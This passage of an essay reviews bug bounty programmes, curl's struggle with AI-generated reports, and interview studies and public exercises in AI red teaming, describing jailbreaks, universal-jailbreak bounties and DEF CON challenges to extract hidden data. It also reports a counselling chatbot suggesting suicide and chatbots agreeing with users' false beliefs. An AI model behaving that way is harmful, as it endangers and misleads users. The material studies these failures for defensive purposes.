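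A duplicate report earns nothing, but it is useful to the company because a flaw that two hunters found independently might well be found by an attacker too. A study of the reward programmes for the Chromium and Firefox browsers used the chance of rediscovery to estimate how difficult each flaw was to find. It also compared the flaws reported by outside hunters, found by the browsers' own security teams and used by attackers, and the types differed significantly. This is better evidence than interviews that the flaws people find depend on who is looking. It does not isolate the effect of background, because employees also have salaries, inside knowledge and different instructions. The researchers recommended paying hunters more for the types of flaw that attackers are likely to use, which suggests that the existing rewards had not drawn enough attention to them.

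Another weakness of the rule is that senders usually lose very little when a report is wrong. Suppose someone can produce a plausible report in five minutes, with a 1% chance of earning $500. Each report is then worth $5 on average, or $60 an hour, several times what the careful hunters in the table make. For every report that earns a bounty, someone else has to read about 99 that don't.

### The people who read the reports

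For *The platformization of cybersecurity*, Plantin and Hurel (2025) interviewed 13 people who managed bounty programmes at ten companies. Bounty platforms advertise themselves as intermediaries, but they left these managers with a lot of coordinating work. Plantin and Hurel compare the arrangement to a taxi app whose passengers must first find the drivers and persuade them to come.

The managers' first problem was getting good reports. They received a lot of what they called noise, such as duplicates, out-of-scope flaws and raw output from scanning tools, and one manager called it their worst problem. To attract better hunters, they visited universities, explained how complex products worked, and sometimes paid for a useful out-of-scope flaw or a well-written duplicate. One manager found that hunters liked a $20 hoodie more than a $50 gift card. Akgul's respondents ranked merchandise last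 among the benefits of hunting, so it may please hunters who are already getting paid but give others little reason to start.

Companies can pay the platform to triage reports, but managers still had to teach the triagers about their products, and in one case had to teach them to treat hunters with more respect. Someone inside the company then had to take responsibility for each valid report. One manager told a colleague that anyone could open a confidential document, and the colleague replied that it didn't matter because "people don't have the link". Another compared the conversation with a product's developers to telling parents they had an ugly baby. The company and the hunter then negotiated over publication, and hunters often opened by announcing a 90-day deadline. One company sent its whole team on a conflict-resolution course created by a former FBI hostage negotiator.

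Even so, most managers enjoyed dealing with hackers directly and did not want the platform to do more. Plantin and Hurel recruited some of these managers from customer testimonials on the platforms' websites, so they probably missed managers who had given up on bounties. Their account still shows that a report helps users only after someone has understood it, accepted it and found a person able to fix the problem.

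### How curl's bounty ended

The curl project kept unusually open records of this work. It started its bounty with HackerOne in April 2019, and the Internet Bug Bounty, a fund supported by software companies, later took over the payments. By January 2024 the project had received 415 reports. Of these, 64 described real vulnerabilities, and most of another 77 described ordinary bugs. Hunters had earned over $70,000, an average of about $170 per report submitted.

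Two-thirds of the reports were useless, but Stenberg did not consider them a serious problem, because he could usually dismiss them quickly. Many came from people who searched the code for suspicious patterns and reported whatever turned up. Then language models made poor reports look like good ones. On December 28, 2023, a user with a decent reputation on HackerOne reported a memory error in clear English, with details and a proposed fix. Stenberg read the code three times within 19 minutes and could not find the error. He asked the user where it was, got a series of confused answers and closed the report that afternoon. The answers looked as if a model had written them, but he could not be sure.

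Triagers rely on cues as much as hunters do. A detailed report with a fix used to be a fairly good sign that its author understood the code. AI models can now write both the report and the fix for someone who doesn't, so the cue has lost much of its value.

By July 2025 curl was getting about two reports a week. Around 20% were AI slop, meaning worthless text generated by a model, and only about 5% were genuine, according to *Death by a thousand slops* (Stenberg, 2025). Each report took three or four of the seven people on the security team between half an hour and three hours each. Some of them had only about three hours a week for curl. HackerOne lowered the reputation of people who sent bad reports, but newcomers could open another account.

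By these figures, about three-quarters of the reports were neither genuine nor obviously the work of AI. Stenberg suspected that models had misled many of these reporters too, less visibly. He also thought that hunters might already have found the easier flaws, and that more people were trying to present minor problems as critical. If he was right, part of the decline would have happened without AI.

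Some people suggested charging a fee for each report and refunding it if the report was good. This would directly address the imbalance in the invented example, but Stenberg rejected it because international payments would create more work and the fee might keep out people with real findings. In one week of December 2025, the project received twelve reports through HackerOne and confirmed none, though good ones were arriving by email, according to Stenberg (2025), in *[Daniel's week] December 20, 2025*. The next month, seven submissions arrived within sixteen hours, according to ITPro's *Curl open source bug bounty program scrapped*.

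Curl's bug bounty ended on January 31, 2026, after 87 confirmed vulnerabilities and more than $100,000 in rewards. The share of reports that proved genuine had fallen from above 15% to below 5%. In a notice quoted in TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*, the project said the bounty gave people "too strong incentives" to invent problems in bad faith.

Money cannot be the whole explanation. HackerOne gave Stenberg figures comparing curl with other open-source projects that paid bounties, including Ruby, Node and Rails. Report volumes at those projects had stayed roughly flat or fallen slightly, while curl's had risen sharply. HackerOne sells bounty services, so it has an interest in showing that the surge in reports was not widespread. But Stenberg published the comparison even though it complicated his own explanation, and he left open why curl had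 suffered more.

### Better reports, and far more of them

When the project stopped paying bounties, it moved its reporting to GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The number of reports fell, but Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] February 12, 2026* cautioned that the change of site might be responsible and that some slop still arrived. GitHub also emailed confidential reports in full and gave the team no way to publish invalid reports or label them as slop. On March 1 the project returned to HackerOne, still without rewards. Two weeks later, no reporter had questioned the lack of payment, according to Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] March 13, 2026*.

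The reports that arrived after the return were much better. Stenberg (2026) wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* that by April they were coming in at about twice the 2025 rate, nearly all with help from AI, and that 15–16% described genuine vulnerabilities. A larger share of the others identified real bugs.

Better AI models are a more likely explanation for the rise in report quality than curl's decision to stop paying for reports. AI tools were improving in the same months, and maintainers of more than 25 other projects told Stenberg that they saw the same trend. One of those projects was Firefox, which has its own reward programme. The case does show that a well-known project can get plenty of good reports without paying for them. An obscure one might not, and some of curl's reporters may have had an employer paying for their time.

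Good reports were a greater burden than bad ones because the team could not dismiss them. By May curl was receiving more than one a day, four to five times the 2024 rate. Stenberg was spending almost all his time checking claims, writing fixes and working out when each flaw had entered the code. His wife expressed concern about his hours for the first time. For all of July, the project accepted vulnerability reports only from paying customers. The maintainers returned to features they had neglected, and no emergency occurred, though Stenberg said it was too early to know whether attackers had benefited from the pause.

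Since October 26, 2026, the project has asked people to report low- or medium-severity flaws in public. Stenberg hopes outsiders will help assess and fix them. The policy also gives attackers more time to exploit a flaw before users get the fix, a risk the team accepts because these flaws do limited harm.

### Finding flaws and judging them

The curl records show which parts of the work AI has taken over. In May, Anthropic's Mythos model examined about 178,000 lines of curl's code and listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. According to Stenberg, the security team accepted one, of low severity. Of the other four, three were documented behaviour and one was an ordinary bug. In November, Anthropic's OSS Scanner, a service that checks important open-source projects, sent 45 claimed vulnerabilities. Stenberg and the team confirmed five, and found that 36 were ordinary bugs and three were not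 bugs. The remaining report proposed a fix that would have created the vulnerability it warned about.

Of the 45 reports, 41 pointed to something that needed fixing, but only five described actual vulnerabilities. That number was lower because the team had recently become stricter about what counted as a vulnerability. Stenberg adds that human hunters are also poor at telling vulnerabilities from other bugs. They have a financial reason to exaggerate, whereas a scanner that isn't paid per flaw presumably does it because it cannot determine how people use curl. Many of the flaws required combinations of options that no application was likely to use.

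In September Luna Tong of Anthropic also used the scanner to make a much more important discovery, the worst flaw found in curl for years, which in rare conditions could let a server run its own code on a user's machine. The team released the fix in October, along with fixes for 21 lesser vulnerabilities. In May Stenberg had written that AI tools found new examples of familiar errors, not new kinds of error. The September flaw, though serious, fits that description because it was a mistake in handling memory.

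Stenberg has also tried to write down what a good report needs. It should open with a few sentences by a human explaining the problem, then give a script that triggers it, a proposed fix and the earliest version affected. Models now do much of this well, including the scripts, which used to be a difficult part of a hunter's job and now take "just a prompt or two". The opening sentences help show whether the reporter has understood the flaw, because someone who cannot write them probably has not.

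The Internet Bug Bounty, the fund that had paid curl's rewards, ran into the same imbalance. It has paused new submissions after awarding more than $1.5 million since 2012, according to Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research*. Until then, 80% of its payouts had gone to finding flaws and 20% to fixing them. HackerOne, which the fund operates through, said AI had changed the balance between the two. Node.js' *Discontinuing security bug bounties* explains that the pause ended the project's rewards, since it is run by volunteers and has no budget of its own for them.

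AI shortens the search for flaws but also makes duplicate reports more likely, because many hunters are running similar models on the same code. Stenberg already sees detailed duplicates that he thinks people could not have written independently without AI. If this continues, paying the first finder will mostly reward speed. Programmes could get more for their money by paying for fixes, or for flaws that the common tools miss.

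### Bounties for AI systems

AI companies adopted the bounty early, but mainly for conventional security flaws. When OpenAI opened its programme in April 2023, it paid for flaws such as those that exposed users' data. It excluded jailbreaks, false statements and harmful answers, saying these were not separate bugs that someone could directly fix, and sent people to a feedback form instead. Google made a similar distinction when it set up a bounty for its AI products in October 2025. It would pay for attacks that made an AI assistant leak someone's data or change their account without permission, but not for jailbreaks or offensive output.

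Companies have made an exception for some jailbreaks. In August 2024 Anthropic offered invited testers up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak in areas such as biological weapons and cyberattacks. A universal jailbreak is a single method that gets a model past its refusals on many questions. In 2025 OpenAI offered $25,000 for one that worked on ten questions about biology and chemistry. These jailbreaks suit a bounty well because the company chooses the questions in advance, anyone can rerun the method, and a tester either passes or fails.

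Bug bounties are poorly suited to harms that can't be triggered reliably. Suppose, with invented figures, that a chatbot gives dangerous advice in one of every 200 conversations about a certain medicine. A triager who repeats the reporter's question ten times has only about a 5% chance of seeing the problem, and would need about 600 attempts for a 95% chance. The triager would probably mark the report invalid. Yet if 100,000 people a month ask about the medicine, about 500 of them get the dangerous advice.

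The duplicate rule is also hard to apply, because a thousand differently worded questions may bring out the same tendency, and it is not obvious whether a second report describes the same flaw or a new one. There isn't always an owner to send a report to, either. A programmer can correct a line of code, whereas changing a model's tendency may mean retraining it, with side effects elsewhere. Some harms do not appear in any single answer. If a model gives women slightly worse career advice, each conversation may look reasonable, and only comparing many of them would reveal the difference.

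These exclusions make it harder to tell whether a security background narrows what AI testers notice. A tester who cares about bad medical advice but needs to earn a living will look for data leaks, because those pay. The tester's reports would then seem to show a security specialist's blind spots, even if the tester had none. Researchers who use bounty records to study testers' habits would first have to account for each program's scope.

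Bounties can also cover bias. In 2021 Twitter held a short contest to find bias in the program that cropped users' pictures. It published the code and a scoring guide that gave points for the harm shown. The winner, who received $3,500, generated altered versions of faces and showed that the program favoured those that looked younger, slimmer and lighter-skinned. This turned a vague complaint about bias into a test that others could repeat. The contest worked partly because the program did one narrow job, and a general-purpose chatbot would be much harder to cover this way.

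The contest is a case study in an Algorithmic Justice League report on extending bounties to such harms. According to Smith (2022), in *Bug bounties for algorithmic harms*, the report calls for more protection for outside researchers and some guarantee that findings become public. Ellis has been more wary of spreading the model. In his talk at the Belfer Center's *AI Cyber Lunch*, he discussed how programmes would need to change, given the risks they already create for workers and the public.

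In *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), Longpre, Klyman and colleagues propose a broader system for reporting "flaws", which include safety and social problems as well as security ones. Outside testers would file standard reports, and developers would accept reports of a wide range of flaws and promise not to sue people who test in good faith. The system would also include a shared way to pass reports on to every company affected, since a jailbreak that works on one model often works on others.

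Hunters already value legal protection, which Akgul's respondents ranked fourth among the benefits of bounties, well above reputation. A standard report form could help with harms that appear only occasionally if it asked how many times the reporter had tried and how often the problem occurred. But curl's experience suggests that judging the reports would be harder than creating the form. Models can now fill in such forms at great length, a wide scope would invite far more reports than a narrow one, and for many of these harms no script can show whether a report is right.

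## Interviews with people who red team AI systems

Bounty records leave out most of the people who test AI systems. The first people to attack chatbots mostly did it for fun, and many who do it now are employees or contractors whose findings stay inside a company. Researchers have had to interview these people to learn how they work.

### The first enthusiasts

After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, people posted many screenshots on Twitter and Reddit of the chatbot breaking its own rules. For *Summon a Demon and Bind It* (2023), Inie, Stray and Derczynski interviewed 28 people who were attacking language models that December and the following January. They began with those most active online and asked each to suggest others. After the first interview, they asked participants to share their screens and attack a model while explaining what they were doing, to bring out tacit knowledge.

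The participants included research scientists, a game designer, an artist and someone who did inventory at a cannabis farm. Some had doctorates, and others had not gone beyond high school. Of the about 25 job descriptions they gave, only "penetration tester" was plainly a security job, though some of the engineers and scientists may have worked on security too. Nearly all the participants were men. The researchers approached twelve people who were not men, but only four agreed to an interview.

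The participants had no agreed name for the activity. Six called it prompt engineering and four called it red teaming, while others preferred words such as "scrying" and "spellcasting". The researchers chose "LLM red teaming" (for large language models) after the interviews and defined it by five characteristics.

Red teaming is limit-seeking. One participant explained that a prompt engineer tries to get a model to do what the engineer wants, while a red teamer tries to get it to do what its creators do not want. Participants most often described the model as a fortress with walls to get around. Red teaming is also non-malicious. Participants said they attacked models out of curiosity, for enjoyment or to warn others, and denied any interest in committing crimes. Finally, it is manual, which means a person writes the prompts. Because the prompts are in ordinary language, people could attack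 a computer system without knowing how to program.

Red teaming also depends on a team, though often an informal one. Participants adapted one another's prompts and were careful to give credit. One insisted that most of the examples in his blog post were other people's work. Finally, red teaming takes an "alchemist mindset", a willingness to mix things together without knowing why they work. One participant objected to the word "toolbox" because people usually know what a tool is for. He thought his techniques were more like a "pile of powders and potions".

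Two of these characteristics depend heavily on how the researchers designed the study. They recruited people who shared their attacks openly, so they were unlikely to meet anyone with criminal plans, and they were interested in prompts that people wrote by hand. One of the first interviewees also joined the team to help analyse the interviews. His knowledge of the subject was useful, but his involvement makes the account less independent.

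We learn more about the skill from the alchemist mindset. A physicist could explain why the wire in Collins's laser mattered, but the people attacking language models in 2022 often knew that a prompt worked when possibly nobody knew why.

### How techniques spread

One participant thought the core of the community was at most a dozen people on Twitter. They met in group chats and built on each other's ideas, as improv actors do. Others shared attacks on Reddit, Discord and TikTok, and professionals from different companies had an invitation-only Slack group. One professional team had started with a method from academic research. When its targets began to produce text instead of numbers, the team went back to "square one" and built up a collection of techniques, as the Twitter users were doing.

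The community was a trading zone much like Bugtraq, but it had no single archive. Most of the red teamers had no system for recording their prompts or the models' answers, and several felt they should have one. They kept notes in different places, and much of what the community knew existed only as screenshots scattered across the internet. A few people collected examples and added explanations, and newcomers depended heavily on their work.

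Participants often relied on intuition. One said he could make "snap judgments about what techniques will work", but the researchers did not measure how often such judgements succeeded. By Kahneman and Klein's standards, the conditions for developing reliable intuition were mixed. Participants got an answer within seconds, but developers kept changing the models, and they saw attacks stop working from one week to the next. Inie and colleagues found that specific techniques went out of date sooner than the broader strategies behind them, so some experience probably carried over to new models.

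Most participants worried less about the offensive answers that made the news than about conventional security problems and the new risks that came with language models. Few appear to have had security jobs, so people evidently don't need a security background to see AI mainly as a security problem. Participants also came across harms that involved no attack. One participant testing a counselling model told it about fairly ordinary problems, and it suggested that he kill himself.

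Many of the techniques in the study no longer work, and the researchers call their findings a snapshot. In early 2023 hardly any companies had formal red teams for language models. The interviews are a good record of how the practice began, but they can't show how people learn it now that it is a job.

### Red teaming as a job

Ren, Cheon and Li interviewed 17 people in China for *Organization Matters*, a study of red teaming as a job. The participants included employees of technology companies, contractors, university researchers and an expert on crisis management. They were 26 years old on average, and only two were women. More than half had been red teaming for less than a year, and none for more than four years.

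The interviewees described their work differently. Two who worked for outsourcing firms said they acted as hackers and looked for security flaws. Employees of technology companies more often talked about assessing a system's answers and how people reacted to them. This difference may come from their backgrounds, but it could just as well come from what their clients and employers were paying for.

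Some employers defined the task very narrowly. One participant worked on a program that wrote comments under people's social media posts. His team of four divided up a list of keywords to monitor. They met to coordinate but did not discuss any broader goal. The crisis expert tested a government chatbot using a list of four to five thousand sensitive terms, which government agencies and monitoring firms had compiled. His job was to write prompts and see whether the chatbot repeated any of the terms.

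The same expert's manager told the testers to "use your imaginations" and to avoid attacks already documented online, because the engineers would have fixed those. That assumption was unsafe, since Sandia's red team had broken into its customers' systems using only public attacks.

Knowing the developers well could also narrow a tester's search for faults. One participant said that testers who knew how their colleagues had trained a model tended to look for faults related to the training, which were the faults the developers had prepared for. For a similar reason, one software tester in Votipka's study had tried not to learn too much about her product.

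Eleven participants said that testing started after the developers had built the system, and in four cases it could come just before release. By then a serious finding was expensive to fix. A team testing weather prediction software got into the underlying system, paused the sensors that supplied its data, and made the software produce false disaster reports. Managers at first thought the reports might be useful for promotion on social media, but later became furious and ordered the team to stop. "They want the blue team to win," one tester said, referring to the defenders. In another test, a manager began hinting on the fifth day that the attackers should let the defenders win.

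Companies also had little reason to look for problems that regulators would not punish. An engineer at an online retailer said her company aimed to be the second least compliant in the industry.

### Who does the work nobody wants

Many of the testers had little authority. In one government project, six junior testers faced 17 senior engineers on the defending side, and another red team consisted of four part-time interns. An intern might find a flaw as easily as anyone else but have much more trouble getting a senior engineer to redesign the system.

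One woman said that at first, most of the people at her company who tested for AI-generated pornography were men. Some found the work upsetting, including one who said it had affected his sex life, and they left or moved to other tasks. Managers considered women more stable and less likely to quit, and women gradually took over all the work. This account comes from one of only two women in the study, so it can't show how common the practice is, but it does show how an employer can give people more of the worst work because they are reluctant to complain.

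Most of the companies provided no formal psychological support. Workers relied on each other or kept quiet, and one felt that he was adding to his colleagues' distress.

The women and interns in these accounts may well have noticed things their seniors missed. Inexperience isn't necessarily a disadvantage when testing a product for the public. But they had little say in what to test, so their employers probably didn't benefit much from what they knew.

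### Harms that testers did not see

Interviewees gave vague answers when the researchers asked whom they were trying to protect. One said teenagers, another mentioned people who easily believe what they are told, and a third said "only consumers" of her company's shopping service. Few had used any research about the product's users. Ren, Cheon and Li concluded that subtler harms to vulnerable users tended to go unnoticed until after release.

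The clearest examples come from teams that did hear from users. One company was building a chatbot for psychological therapy, and the psychologists who advised it during design and testing supplied questionnaires that work well in a clinic. The questionnaires confused or annoyed people when they came from a chatbot, and long ones could make them anxious, so the company shortened them. Another team surveyed users about false information, such as a mistaken weather or disaster alert, and found that elderly people who had encountered it once were unlikely to trust the technology again.

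Testing for forbidden keywords would not have revealed either problem, because a questionnaire can be too long without containing a sensitive word, and a false weather alert may look just like a true one. Hiring better hackers would not have been enough either. Even the psychologists, who had relevant expertise, did not foresee how people would react to a machine, perhaps because their experience was with human therapists.

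Seventeen interviews cannot show how common these arrangements are in China, and lists of politically sensitive terms may matter less elsewhere. The interviews were also mostly with testers, and the managers who stopped a test might have given other reasons. Still, the study suggests that narrow assignments, like a bounty's scope, can make testers miss harms whatever their background.

### Outsourcing and strain

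AI companies are also moving some of this work to outside firms, often overseas, as social media companies did with content moderation. Gillespie and colleagues warn that outsourced workers have less job security than employees and few chances of promotion. Employees, however, may not be free to refuse a task. Companies sometimes compensate outside experts with computing credits, job opportunities or bragging rights. Bounty hunters work under similar uncertainty, though they can choose their targets. Their essay does not include an estimate of how many red teamers work under each arrangement.

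Red teamers have to help produce harmful material, whereas content moderators look at material that other people have made. A tester might spend the day writing as a white supremacist would, using the movement's coded language, to find out whether a model will produce similar content. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2025) calls this "interactional labor". It cites interviews in which red teamers reported guilt, poor sleep and intrusive thoughts, and in which people felt worse about themselves as they got better at the work. "The more sinister your imagination, the better your work," one red teamer wrote in a newspaper article quoted by Gillespie and colleagues.

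Red teamers know they are talking to software, but this may not fully protect them from stress. Pendse and colleagues describe a virtual reality version of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment, in which participants gave electric shocks to a simulated woman when she answered questions wrongly. The participants showed signs of stress even though they knew she was not real. The reaction was weaker but still present when she communicated only by text.

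The evidence on red teamers themselves is thin and somewhat mixed. The crowdworkers in Anthropic's 2022 project generally felt positive about their tasks. They had less reason to dread the work than someone who has to look at violent images every day. Gillespie and colleagues caution against assuming that an event was safe because nobody used the on-call therapists, since people may have needed help but been unwilling to ask for it.

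Pendse and colleagues suggest that red teamers borrow practices from other professions. Actors, for example, use routines to step out of a role and then talk about it with others. A red teamer could keep a separate computer profile for testing, and a manager could vary people's assignments so that nobody spends months on the same kind of harm. Pendse and colleagues base these suggestions on similarities between red teaming and the other professions, and did not test the practices on red teamers.

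The strain may also affect how well people test. Testers who quit take their tacit knowledge with them, and others may avoid the subjects they find most upsetting. The shortage of experienced testers in the Chinese study could be a sign of high turnover, but the field is so new that companies may also have only recently started hiring.

### How judgement becomes a dataset

An experienced red teamer's judgement can outlast the job if it goes into a dataset of prompts or conversations designed to draw harmful answers from a model. Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, interviewed 22 people who work with such datasets. Twelve had created their own and ten had reused other people's. All had a background in computer science, and 15 were doctoral students. The researchers invited 16 people from industry but only three agreed, so the study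 mainly describes public research.

Someone first has to decide which harms to include. One participant's prompts were mostly about illegal activities, which he considered more serious than fake news about celebrities. To test how models treat stigmatised groups, another team asked people about stigmas and read earlier papers. They kept only the stigmas that seemed reasonable to them and to people living in the United States.

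The dataset's creators then express those choices as prompts. They can write the prompts themselves, collect them from contests, or ask a language model to produce some for each category. The finished dataset keeps the prompts and usually the category labels, but it may not record which harms the creators considered and left out.

Other researchers then take prompts from the dataset for their own experiments. Choosing a popular dataset often makes sense because it lets them compare their results fairly with earlier work, but they also adopt its categories. Two participants took prompts from AdvBench, a widely used set of 500, and another used BeaverTails, which sorts harmful questions into 14 categories.

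Many also filter the prompts automatically. One participant used a moderation tool to pick out adversarial prompts, then kept only those whose answers a second tool classified as harmful. A prompt that led to a harm neither tool recognised would be dropped from the collection.

Finally, someone has to score the results. There are usually too many answers for people to read, so researchers ask another language model to judge them. They often report the attack success rate:

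attack success rate = attacks judged successful / attacks tried

This measurement depends on all the earlier choices, even though it looks objective. Suppose a dataset contains 490 prompts about crime and 10 about medicine, and a developer fixes only the failures on crime. The figures in this table are invented.

| | Crime | Medicine | Whole dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 490 | 10 | 500 |
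| Successful attacks before the fix | 10 | 8 | 18 (3.6%) |
| Successful attacks after the fix | 0 | 8 | 8 (1.6%) |

The overall rate falls by more than half, but the model still gives harmful answers to eight of the ten medical questions. A developer who sees only the overall rate may think the model is now fairly safe. If the next researcher uses the same dataset to show further progress, the decision to include so few medical questions will affect that result too.

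This is a strong form of codification, because anyone can run the prompts without knowing how to write them, just as script kiddies could run exploits from Bugtraq. A company can also test every new model in the same way. But an exploit that doesn't work usually fails in an obvious way, while a badly chosen category of harm is harder to notice because it still produces a score that looks normal.

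### Whose judgement it is

People who reuse datasets notice some of the problems. One participant removed 100 prompts about copyright from a popular dataset, HarmBench, because he disagreed with how its creators had labelled them. Another found that many of the over 100 harmful actions listed in BeaverTails were the same action in different words. Even so, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues found that people rarely challenged the definitions of harm they had inherited.

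Some of the judgements would be difficult for anyone. One participant had moved abroad for his research and could not decide whether prompts about smoking cannabis were harmful, because the law was different at home. Several said it was hard to classify mixed answers, such as one that began with a refusal but then gave the information. Another participant pointed out that "jailbreaks aren't always as harmful as they seem", because a model may respond to a dangerous request with instructions that don't work.

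An expert could settle some of these cases. A chemist can tell whether instructions for making a poison are accurate, and a lawyer would know more about copyright than most computer scientists. But none of the 22 participants had worked on red teaming with anyone from outside computer science.

Participants' training appeared to influence how they thought about the task. Twenty of the 22 saw it as a search through an enormous range of possible prompts, an approach the researchers associate with reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error. They wanted to cover as much of that range as possible and find attacks that worked often. The other two came from natural language processing and treated red teaming more like the familiar problem of detecting offensive or contradictory text. Nineteen participants tested single prompts, and only three studied longer conversations,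 where a harmful intention can emerge gradually.

The comparison is weak because one group has only two people. But both ways of thinking come from computer science, and neither starts with the question of who will use the model. If testers overlook users, their habits may come from machine learning as much as from hacking. The researchers' own training probably influenced their conclusion that dataset builders pay too little attention to users and their circumstances, since they work in human–computer interaction, a field that studies both. They acknowledge that their backgrounds shaped the study, but the participants' accounts largely support the conclusion.

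More recently, researchers have tried to produce more prompts while preserving human judgement. *Bridging the Scale Gap* (2026) describes a method for testing image generators that uses human-written prompts as "seeds" for a larger collection. The goal is to find prompts that seem innocent but lead to unsafe or biased pictures, which often affect groups that developers know little about. The method makes good human prompts more useful, but it also makes the choice of who writes them more important, because any gaps in the seeds could carry over to the whole collection.

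### Routes into the work

Hackers and AI red teamers both often begin by teaching themselves. In Schachner and Wachter's survey, 93% of respondents had learned security through self-study and 55% through formal education. The enthusiasts Inie interviewed learned by trying things and copying one another. Like hackers in the 1990s, some hoped this would lead to a career. "I want somebody to hire me to do this," one said. Their hope was realistic because AI companies urgently needed testers and were already using the jailbreak collections that enthusiasts had posted.

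Beginners can start more easily with chatbots than with software, because anyone can type a question and read the answer. How to progress from there to expertise is less obvious. Hackers can practise on graded puzzles or old versions of programs, but companies often withdraw old versions of their chatbots, so a learner may be unable to try a published jailbreak on the model it was written for. Downloadable models avoid this problem, because anyone can keep a copy.

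Apprenticeship has not carried over well to AI red teaming either. The junior testers in China did small, useful jobs, like Lave and Wenger's apprentice tailors. But a tester who checks a quarter of a keyword list may never see how people use the whole product, or move on to harder work.

Secrecy makes it harder to learn from people at other companies. Red teamers often sign agreements not to discuss the flaws they find, so their best work may never be written up. Pendse and colleagues propose a professional body, modelled on actors' unions, with members from many companies. It could negotiate for better conditions and hold conferences where members shared methods as far as their contracts allowed. They also suggest that testers at different companies could talk to each other about how the work affects them, which the agreements may not forbid. These conversations could make testers feel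 less alone, but would not teach them much about finding flaws.

Public events are more open. For *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues (2025) interviewed 26 people and observed three such events. They ask whether the public at these events is "an object being secured, or a resource being used". The MacArthur Foundation, one of the project's funders, says in its summary, *Red Teaming for Public Interest AI*, that red teaming can also teach people about the limits of AI tools. A single event can introduce someone to the work, but it can't provide the years of varied practice that the hackers in Votipka's study had.

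Researchers were still discussing how to support these skills in April 2026, at a workshop at CHI, a major human–computer interaction conference. The organisers, Qian, Chandhiramowuli and colleagues, wanted to expand red teaming without losing testers' expertise or harming their well-being. Their paper, *Human Expertise for AI Red-Teaming and Scalable Evaluation* (2026), proposed libraries of test scenarios and ways to check automated results against expert judgement. Testers who had never written a research paper could apply by answering a few short questions.

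*Scaling Human-Centered AI Red Teaming*, Han and E's statement for the workshop, argues that employers should treat red teaming as a chance to learn as well as a way to find failures. It says that current ways of working give testers little help in improving their judgement over time. This is their opinion, based partly on Han's experience as a consultant, but it fits the interviews well. A tester who reports a harmful answer and never hears whether it mattered cannot learn from the decision to report it.

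Courses and certificates in AI red teaming exist, but the interview studies do not describe one that employers generally expected. People got into the work through research, software jobs, internships and online reputations. Designing one certificate for everybody would also be difficult. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026), which is mainly about how written instructions affect testers, sorts earlier exercises by whether the participants were expert red teamers, experts in other subjects, crowdworkers or members of the public. A doctor who can recognise dangerous advice and a hacker who can get past a model's refusals have different skills, and a company may need both.

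An exam could test the hacker's skill fairly well by giving every candidate the same model and a list of answers to obtain from it, much as the bounties for universal jailbreaks do. It would be much harder to test whether candidates can judge how serious an answer is, or think of a harm that isn't on the syllabus. Examiners would be tempted to take their questions from existing datasets, and new testers would then learn to look for the harms that a small group of computer scientists had chosen several years earlier.

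## Reviews of what AI red teaming exercises test

Organisers of public AI red teaming exercises usually publish the task they set, how many people took part and how they judged success. Their reports show fairly precisely what testers were looking for. Companies disclose much less about their private tests, so the public exercises may not be typical.

### Crowdworkers and an undefined harm

*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes Anthropic's early project with crowdworkers. The 324 workers, all in the United States, made 38,961 attacks on models of three sizes. The researchers suggested a few topics but let workers choose their own. At each turn, the worker saw two replies from the model and picked the more harmful one. This gave workers twice as many chances to catch a bad reply, and gave the researchers pairs of replies to train on.

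The researchers did not define "harmful", because they considered the idea complex and subjective. Instead, they used the workers' choices to train another model to score how harmless an answer was, then used those scores to make chatbots safer. About 50 workers made roughly 80% of the attacks, or some 600 each, so a few dozen people's ideas of harm probably influenced the scores heavily.

Most workers earned between $7.50 and $9.50 for a set of five conversations, however long they took. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, which reviews this exercise and five others, found that some people with limited time kept returning to one kind of harm because it was easy to produce. Bug bounty hunters who are paid per flaw have a similar reason to prefer easy ones.

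The crowdworkers in the Anthropic project also missed copyright and trademarks, which experts considered when they tested OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2. These issues are more obvious with an image generator than with a chatbot, so expertise may not be the whole explanation.

This large collection of attacks can't show whether testers' backgrounds affect what they find. Ganguli and colleagues collected it anonymously, so they could not link the attacks to the demographic survey that 115 workers filled in. They also did not know the workers' areas of expertise. Asking each worker one question about their job, and storing the answer with their attacks, would have made the data much more useful for this purpose.

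The researchers' measure of success was also limited, because a count of successful attacks leaves out evasive answers to sensible questions, which fail users too. The models that best resisted attack wrote 16 answers and kept the two that scored as least harmful, but they often stayed harmless by being evasive.

### Hackers look for bias

*AI Red-Teaming Is Not a One-Stop Solution to AI Harms* (Friedler, Singh and colleagues, 2023) describes an exercise at the DEF CON hacker conference in August 2023, where 2,244 people attacked models from eight organisations. Each player had 50 minutes and could choose from 21 challenges that the organisers had set in advance. One was to get a model to reveal a hidden credit card number. Others were to make it claim to be a licensed therapist, or assert that people of a certain group were less valuable than others. The organisers sorted the challenges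 using the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a statement of principles for protecting the public.

Some participants said this was not really red teaming, because nobody could discover a kind of failure the organisers hadn't already listed. The objection is reasonable if the aim is to find unforeseen failures. But players still had to work out how to cause each failure, which is also part of the skill.

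The published totals are hard to reconcile. Friedler and colleagues report more than 1,000 submissions for each challenge, which would make at least 21,000. The organisers report just over 17,000 conversations, and ITPro Today's *Hackers Competed to Uncover AI Chatbots’ Weaknesses* gives 2,702 submissions. These figures may measure different things. Friedler and colleagues also report that judges accepted about half the submissions. This does not mean that the models failed half the time, because players presumably submitted the conversations they thought had worked.

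The report's conclusions are more useful than its totals. OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024) reproduces the report's main findings, which divide the challenges into factuality, bias, misdirection and cybersecurity. The methods that worked best were hard to tell apart from ordinary use. People often give a chatbot personal details or say what they believe, and it may then agree with them even when they are wrong. Hackers do something similar on purpose when they manipulate an employee into helping them. According to ITPro Today, players found it fairly hard to make the chatbots break their rules but very easy to get them to say something false.

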